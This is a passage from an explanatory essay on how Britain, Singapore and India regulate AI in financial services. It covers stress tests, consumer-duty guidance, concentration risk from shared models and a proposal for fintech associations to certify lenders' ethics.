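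The Bank's reply is the most detailed. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), its deputy governor for financial stability wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". Both sides could cite this assessment. Watching closely is sensible while the danger is small, provided the authorities can act as fast as firms adopt the technology. The FCA took nine months to publish the guidance the MPs had requested.

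Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable but did not promise the one the MPs wanted. The Bank was studying how different paths of AI investment might affect the economy and markets, for instance if the prices of AI companies collapsed. It was also adding AI scenarios to its tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns. The investment study does little to test whether a bank could cope if its own AI systems failed or traded badly, because an investment crash would hurt even banks that use no AI. The tests of cyberattacks and breakdowns come closer to doing so.

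### What Britain had delivered by December 2026

In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, in which Sheldon Mills looks ahead to 2030. He drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups, evidence from firms and consumer bodies, and a comparison with other countries. He expects firms and customers to delegate more and more decisions to AI systems, which will act within limits that people set.

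*FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues at Skadden, 2026) reports that Mills considered the British approach a credible foundation, but thought regulators could no longer supervise firms one by one when those firms share the same AI suppliers. Two of his seven recommendations would change the FCA itself, which would use AI agents in its supervision and reconsider which companies it regulates. The second of these is due by early January 2027, according to the timetable in A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

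Mills also proposed a public-interest AI service to help people manage money. In 2019, one participant in the Newcastle focus groups had wanted something similar because he doubted that a bank's money coach would be on his side.

On the MPs' three recommendations, the authorities had got this far by early December:

| Recommendation | What the authorities did |
|---|---|
| Guidance on consumer rules and senior managers | The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October |
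| Stress tests specific to AI | The Bank chose to put AI scenarios into its existing analysis and testing |
| Designation of major AI and cloud companies | Regulators have overseen four cloud companies since 13 July, and the Treasury plans more designations |

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes its examples from firms and from the regulator's inspections and testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reprints an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when something breaks). The examples create no new duties. But Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and keep evidence of how they comply, which would mean treating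 the examples much like rules.

On 24 November the FCA added expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026) reports that the FCA warned firms to communicate transparently with customers. The FCA has much less power over technology companies that sell no regulated product, so its expectations may be little more than advice for many of the companies it addressed until it decides which ones to regulate.

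### Specific rules or general duties

Consumer advocates have long doubted that firms will look for unfair results unless they are told exactly what to measure. In 2022 Citizens Advice examined the car insurance costs of people who had come to it with debts. It found that people of colour paid about £250 a year more on average than white people, and it called on insurers to audit and account for their pricing. The figure does not prove discrimination, because it does not control for every risk factor. Advocates argue that customers and charities cannot settle the question without the insurers' data. A rule requiring every firm to test its models by group and publish the results would let outsiders check them, whereas a duty to deliver "good outcomes" leaves the firm to judge its own results first.

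The finance industry prefers general duties. When the Bank and the FCA consulted on AI in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using it safely, according to Breeden. Technology also changes faster than rules, so a detailed rule from 2022 would have dealt with credit models and overlooked AI agents. And a duty that covers every harmful product applies whether or not a system counts as AI, a question that is a real difficulty with the EU's law.

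Firms have not been entirely satisfied with the general duties either. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission from an industry lobby group, asked for targeted clarity on how the duties apply when a firm depends on unregulated technology companies. Some members wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted the regulator to show evidence of a problem before clarifying anything.

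As the industry argues, rules about particular techniques go out of date, but rules about testing are less prone to this. A regulator could require firms to compare refusal rates every three months for customers with and without a recorded vulnerability, whether a decision tree, a language model or a clerk makes the decisions. This comparison would also have exposed the faulty screening tool within three months, at least for applicants whom the bank already knew. Firms would lose some privacy if the results were published, but the regulator could keep the figures confidential.

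### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued voluntary principles for AI in 2018 and consulted on more detailed guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026. It based these proposals partly on a 2024 review of how the major banks were using AI, according to Fintech News Singapore's *MAS AI risk management guidelines*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents.

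The proposals had four parts, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists as oversight, risk management systems, controls over the life of each AI system, and the skills and capacity to carry all this out. In practice a firm would first draw up an inventory of every AI system it uses. It would then rank each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it without human checks. An invented bank might produce this:

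| AI use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises internal meetings | Low | High | Low | Light |
| Answers customers' questions about fees | Medium | High | High | Regular tests and an easy way to reach a person |
| Refuses credit card applications | High | Medium | High | Full |

The controls cover data, testing before launch (including for fairness), monitoring after launch, and new checks when the firm or its supplier changes the system. Firms can apply them in proportion to the risk. The firm with the faulty screening tool would list it in its inventory, rate it high-risk because it refuses people without a human check, and test it for fairness before any customer used it. A British bank that takes the Consumer Duty seriously might do the same, but it would have to work out the steps itself.

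The weak point is that firms rank their own systems. A bank could classify the screening tool as routine security software and give it light controls. It could also overlook AI that a supplier has built into ordinary office software.

Singapore's guidelines are more specific than Britain's duties but less binding. The FCA can fine a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty. MAS cannot fine a firm merely for departing from guidelines, but it can consider the departure when it assesses how risky the firm is. Firms in Singapore have longer to prepare, because the parts of the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities from 7 October 2028. In the meantime, firms can use a handbook with case studies that a consortium of 24 financial firms and other companies wrote with MAS and published in March 2026.

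### When many firms rely on the same few models

Neither approach fully addresses the risk that lenders using the same model will wrongly refuse the same people, which no firm can detect from its own records. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If they use different models whose errors are unrelated, all three will refuse one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model on the same data, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a supervisor who inspects the lenders one by one finds no difference. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because many already buy scores from the same credit bureau.

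Shared models could also destabilise markets. If many trading agents run on the same model, they may react to news in the same way and sell at the same moment, pushing prices down further and triggering more selling. Breeden wrote that the Bank was developing simulations with other countries' authorities to find out when AI traders would herd like this. The work may also cover whether firms could give their agents objectives that account for the public interest.

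The third danger is a simple breakdown at a shared supplier, like the one at Amazon in 2025. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA spoke to about 140 firms in 2025, and that they found it hard to tell whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own limits on risk. The regulator later warned of "overreliance" on AI providers in its October guidance, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

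Britain's critical third parties regime lets regulators set standards for the suppliers themselves and make them test their systems and report serious incidents. The first four companies designated are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, although banks can rent some of their models through the designated clouds. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) describes the designations as a rolling programme, so the Treasury could add OpenAI and Anthropic later.

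Designation would not solve the lenders' problem, however. Breeden describes the regime as managing the risk that a supplier's service fails or is disrupted. A model that runs without interruption but gives 50 banks the same wrong answer does not clearly count as a failure or a disruption.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 group of large economies, has warned since 2024 about reliance on a few AI suppliers and about AI systems that make similar trades. In October 2025 it published a report on how to monitor these weaknesses. Under its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, it made sound practices for financial firms' use of AI a priority for 2026, but it cannot force any country to adopt them.

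A bank can protect itself against a breakdown by keeping a second supplier ready, though it must then test and maintain two systems. It has much less reason to protect the market against herding. If it chooses a less popular and slightly worse model, it alone accepts the worse results, while every other firm shares the benefit of a more varied market. Supervisors are therefore better placed than banks to measure how heavily the financial system depends on each model. In 2025 the Bank of England and the FCA set up a forum of firms and officials that is studying this concentration.

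## A proposal for fintech firms to earn a social licence

Britain and Singapore rely mainly on supervisors to make financial AI trustworthy. In February 2021 de Oliveira and Ruiz, who research law and computing at the University of São Paulo, proposed that young fintech firms take on part of this work. Firms from several countries would form an association, write a code of ethics with the people their products affect, and certify the members that follow the code. Certification would give customers some reason to trust a lender they had never heard of.

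There are commercial as well as ethical reasons for the proposal. New fintech firms usually lack capital, a known brand and experience with regulators, and few can afford to consult the public or pay outsiders to check their work. De Oliveira and Ruiz cite an estimate that 95% of fintech firms fail to grow because they do not collaborate. Start-ups fail for many reasons, so the figure is hard to believe, but the cost of consultation and outside checks is a real obstacle.

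### What the association would do

The association would revise its code as products and public attitudes change. It would also test members' machine-learning models in realistic simulations, teach customers how firms use their data, and represent its members in talks with governments. Members would share the cost.

Firms can share the cost of consulting the public and drafting a code more easily than the cost of testing, because every lender's model has its own inputs and customers. Suppose that consultation and drafting cost $500,000, and that testing one credit model costs $100,000. A firm that did both alone would pay $600,000, while each of 50 members sharing the first cost equally would pay $110,000, nearly all of it for testing. Common testing software could reduce that cost too.

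A certificate from such an association would not replace a legal licence. A public authority grants a legal licence at one point in time, often after an expensive procedure, and the market may change soon afterwards. A social licence is continuing acceptance by the people a firm affects, who can withdraw it at any time.

### An idea from mining

Mining and forestry companies began talking about a social licence in the 1990s, when they found that a government permit did not stop local people from opposing them. Villagers who object to a mine can block its road. Daniel Franks and colleagues estimated in 2014 that conflict with a community can cost a large mine about $20 million per week of delay. A mining company therefore has a financial reason to keep its neighbours' acceptance.

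People refused a loan have much less power over a lender than its customers do. They live far apart, do not know one another and have no account to close. The lender loses little by ignoring them unless a regulator, a court or a journalist takes up their case, so a social licence offers the least protection to the people who most need it.

In *Establishing a Social Licence for FinTech*, Aitken, Toreini and colleagues (2020) argued for extending the idea of a social licence to finance. They observed that earlier discussions of such a licence for using data had mostly concerned public services such as health care. Their main point was that a practice can be legal without being socially acceptable. SCHUFA's customers drew the same distinction when they objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank account.

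Aitken and her co-authors thought firms needed to do both technical and social work. The technical part covers robustness, fairness, explainability and lineage (a record of where data and models came from). The social part is a conversation with the public, including people who will never be customers. Customer numbers are a poor substitute for this conversation, since participants in the Newcastle focus groups used services they disliked. The researchers left open what the public wants from fintech firms and whether a single firm can reasonably be expected to consult so widely.

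De Oliveira and Ruiz criticised them for not explaining how to put the idea into practice, and proposed the association as a way to do so. They also drew on the view that trust depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. A certifier could check ability by testing whether a credit model predicts repayment, and integrity by comparing a lender's behaviour with its code of conduct. Benevolence is much harder to certify, because it shows only when caring about customers costs the firm money.

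### Five ways that talk about ethics goes wrong

In the two years to 2019, organisations published more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics. Floridi's *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019) describes five malpractices that this abundance enables or fails to prevent. De Oliveira and Ruiz argue that a social licence could counter all five.

**Ethics shopping** means choosing principles that justify what a firm already does. Since measures of fairness can conflict, a lender could adopt a code that uses only the measure its credit model already meets. This would be harder if applicants the model had rejected helped to write the code. But Floridi's remedy was a clear, shared public standard, and a new association's code would give firms one more to choose from. If that code changed constantly, it could also drift towards whatever the association's members find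 convenient.

**Ethics bluewashing** is the digital version of greenwashing: a firm makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to look more ethical than it is. For example, a lender might advertise an ethics board that meets twice a year and never sees the refusal rates. De Oliveira and Ruiz would counter this with openness, public education and certification, all of which Floridi also recommended. Certification alone may not be enough, since a firm can exaggerate the result of a genuine audit, as an Upstart executive did when he described what the company's monitor had found. The association would have to publish the certifier's findings along with the certificate.

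**Ethics lobbying** uses voluntary codes to delay, weaken or avoid good legislation. For example, loan apps might promise to stop harassing borrowers to head off a licensing law. De Oliveira and Ruiz do not specifically address this risk, although the association they propose would lobby. They wanted it to press for changes to laws that keep data on sex out of credit models, and suggested that such lobbying might have prevented the Apple Card case. A month later, the New York regulator found no sex discrimination in that case, though research by Kelley and colleagues does support changing the law.

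Some lobbying is therefore in the public interest, and a lender and a legislator may disagree in good faith about which laws are good. Floridi suggested that an industry-wide code could help expose lobbying that is not in the public interest. The association could do this by requiring members to publish every submission they send to a government.

**Ethics dumping** means doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and bringing the results back. A European lender might train a model on borrowers' contact lists in a country that allows it, then use the model in Europe. De Oliveira and Ruiz again rely on transparency. Their better answer is that the association would have members from several countries, so one code could apply wherever a member trained its models.

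**Ethics shirking** means doing less ethical work where it seems to bring less return. For example, a bank might test its mortgage model for bias every year but never test the small-loan app it runs in a poorer country. De Oliveira and Ruiz think an association would prevent this by balancing responsibility among its members and making malpractice traceable. But Floridi thought firms shirk because responsibility is unclear, especially when it is delegated or spread among many parties, and an association would spread it further. Singapore's new guidelines instead keep responsibility with the financial firm, which must answer for the AI in its services even if another company developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

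### Who speaks for people refused credit

De Oliveira and Ruiz borrow their list of participants from stakeholder theory, which the management scholar R. Edward Freeman developed in the 1980s. A company's stakeholders are those who can affect its activities and those whom its activities affect. The first group includes banks, regulators and consumers. In the second, De Oliveira and Ruiz include people refused credit, their relatives, start-ups that need loans, and people whose data trained the model. Listing them improves on asking only customers, because a lender's customers are people it accepted.

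The list does not show whose view counts when stakeholders disagree. De Oliveira and Ruiz suggest adapting the Stakeholder Impact Index for this purpose, but leave the adaptation for later. The index, a tool from the construction industry, ranks groups by their likely effect on a project. It combines estimates of each group's legitimacy, power, interest in the outcome and probability of having an impact.

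An index of this kind would probably rank refused applicants at the bottom. Suppose an association simplifies it to power × interest × probability of having an impact, with power and interest scored from 1 to 5. A partner bank that could withdraw its money might score 5 × 4 × 0.9 = 18. Refused applicants care more but can do little, so they might score 1 × 5 × 0.2 = 1. The index suits a builder who wants to know which objections could stop a project. An association that wants to treat people fairly would need an index closer to the opposite, with extra weight for those with the least power.

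Refused applicants would also need representatives. An association could reserve seats for consumer and civil-rights organisations, or invite a random sample of refused applicants and pay them. Organisations have expertise and can persist for years, but they choose their own causes. A random panel is more representative, but its members may defer to the lenders' experts. Using both would offset some of the weaknesses of each. The two groups that negotiated with Upstart had more influence than advisers to an industry association normally would, but they too could not force the company to adopt a fairer model.

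De Oliveira and Ruiz expect everyone to benefit from the arrangement. That is likely for some improvements, such as correcting wrong data, which helps both the applicant and the lender. It is less likely when a fairer model costs investors money, as Upstart's monitor estimated the alternatives would. The association would then have to decide how large a loss its members must accept, but the proposal includes no voting rule or other procedure for this.

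### Who pays the certifier

If each lender hires and pays its own certifier, the certifier has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one loses clients. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported that a factory was just within the legal limit when its emissions were well above it.

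For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show which change mattered most.

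An association of lenders could copy this system, since it already collects fees from all its members. It could put the money into a common fund, assign certifiers by lot and pay for second checks on a few members each year. De Oliveira and Ruiz do not say who would pay or choose the certifiers, but an association could do both more easily than a single start-up.

### What happens to members that fail

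De Oliveira and Ruiz do not describe a penalty for members that break the code. An association that depends on membership fees may hesitate to expel anyone. The US chemical industry's experience suggests that a code without penalties has little effect. Its trade association adopted a safety and environmental code, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s. The management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that, over the following years, members improved their environmental record more slowly than chemical firms outside the programme.

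A lenient certificate can be worse than none, because it attracts the firms that most need a better reputation. Suppose 60 of 100 lenders are honest and 40 are not. A strict certifier passes all 60 honest lenders and rejects 36 of the others, so 60 of the 64 certified lenders (94%) are honest. If the certifier is lenient, half of the honest lenders may decide that the certificate is not worth paying for, while all 40 dishonest ones apply. If it rejects only eight of those, 30 of the 62 certified lenders (48%) are honest. Among the 38 lenders without a certificate, 79% are honest, so a customer would do better to avoid the certified ones.

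Something similar happened with website privacy. The US company TRUSTe sold a seal to websites that met its privacy standards. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly check more than 1,000 times.

De Oliveira and Ruiz reported no trial of their model and left testing to later studies. A useful trial would compare members with similar firms outside the association, before and after the members joined, on measures such as complaints upheld and gaps in refusals. These measures would be stronger evidence than a rise in customers' trust.

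### Singapore's voluntary principles

Singapore has tried something close to the first half of the proposal, in which an industry works out shared ethical rules. In 2018, MAS issued FEAT, a set of 14 voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that it wrote with the industry. OpenGov Asia lists public confidence and trust in AI among the principles' three aims.

The principles told firms not to disadvantage groups systematically without justification, but according to Gradient Institute's *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, they gave no guidance on which of the many fairness measures, if any, was appropriate. A firm could therefore follow the principles and still choose whichever measure suited it.

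MAS then convened the Veritas consortium of banks, insurers and technology companies to turn the principles into a procedure. Its first phase, which ended in January 2021, covered credit scoring and customer marketing. Slides published by Télécom Paris (2021) give the five parts of the fairness assessment. A lender checking a credit model would work through them roughly like this:

1. Describe the system's objectives and context. The lender writes down whom the model is meant to serve and what harm a wrong refusal does.
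2. Examine the data and the model for unintended bias. It might discover that its past borrowers include few people under 25.
3. Measure disadvantage. It chooses a measure, such as the share of creditworthy applicants refused, and compares groups.
4. Justify the use of personal attributes. If the model uses nationality, the lender must show what accuracy it would lose without it.
5. Examine how the lender monitors the system, so that a gap that opens after launch does not go unnoticed.

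The method requires a lender to record which measure it chose and why, which makes ethics shopping easier to spot. It cannot prevent the practice, because the lender still chooses the measure.

Veritas also shows how firms can share costs. The consortium published its software free of charge, so a small fintech firm could use tools that it could not have afforded to develop. The February 2022 release covered fairness, and the June 2023 release covered all four principles. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023), which reprints the regulator's announcement, gives the number of industry members by then as 31. Accenture and Bank of China did most of the development, and seven financial firms tried building the method into their internal controls. Google applied it to detecting fraudulent payments in India, and the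 insurer Swiss Re applied it to a model that helps decide whom to insure.

The evidence that Veritas helped customers is thin. The seven firms reported lessons about their own organisations, such as the need for staff training and for consistent rules across countries. The announcement has no figures on refusals, complaints or prices before and after. DataGuidance's *Singapore* reports that MAS also published a review in June 2022 of how well selected firms put the fairness principles into practice. Such a review is a stronger check than a firm's own account, because MAS can ask to see documents and the firms know it supervises them.

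Industry still dominates these projects. The Singapore FinTech Association was a member of MindForge, a later consortium that wrote the AI risk handbook published in March 2026. This is one of the closest real examples of a fintech association helping to write rules for AI. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* lists the association alongside other trade bodies, investment companies and technology suppliers such as Google and Microsoft. These members know how the systems work, but none of them represents people who have been refused a loan.

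### From voluntary principles to supervision

Eight years after FEAT, Singapore decided not to rely on voluntary principles alone. The guidelines MAS issued in October 2026 are still not law, but the law firm Hogan Lovells expected them and the accompanying handbook to make inspectors more likely to check how firms govern AI. Critics of self-regulation could take this as an admission that the principles were too weak. A kinder reading is that the voluntary work gave MAS tested methods and an industry willing to accept supervision. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that respondents to the consultation, including firms, strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. Both readings are probably partly right, and generative AI had also changed the risks since 2018.

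Industry codes continue to appear where the regulator has not yet decided what to require. In March 2026 the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. In July, MAS and a group of financial and fintech firms published a framework for AI agents. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that the framework adds checkpoints that verify and record what an agent proposes to do before it acts. If a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to $10,000 each, the checkpoint should stop a payment of $12,000 but might not stop one of $9,000 to the wrong supplier.

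Participants have tested the framework in payments, wealth management and compliance, but Xinhua does not report the results. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance firms need on AI agents, so more guidance may follow this voluntary code, as it followed FEAT.

### Certificates and codes elsewhere

Firms can already have their management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that applies to any industry. The standard sets requirements for a company's policies, risk assessments and internal checks, and outside auditors certify companies that meet them. A certificate is evidence that a lender has a procedure for finding bias, but not that its credit model is fair, because the auditors assess how the company is run and set no limit on the gap in refusal rates between groups. The company also normally chooses and pays its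 auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

India has gone further towards the association that de Oliveira and Ruiz imagined. In August 2024 the Reserve Bank of India recognised the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment, an industry body whose members include app-based lenders, as a self-regulatory organisation. The association sets standards of conduct for its members and, under the Reserve Bank's rules, can reprimand or expel them but not fine them. Its remit is fintech conduct in general, not AI in particular.

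The Reserve Bank oversees the Indian association, whereas the 2021 proposal did not require a public regulator. The bank can withdraw its recognition if the association protects its members by harming borrowers, and lenders that need a licence must follow the law whether or not they join. But membership is voluntary, so the operators of the illegal loan apps that do some of the worst harm have no reason to apply.
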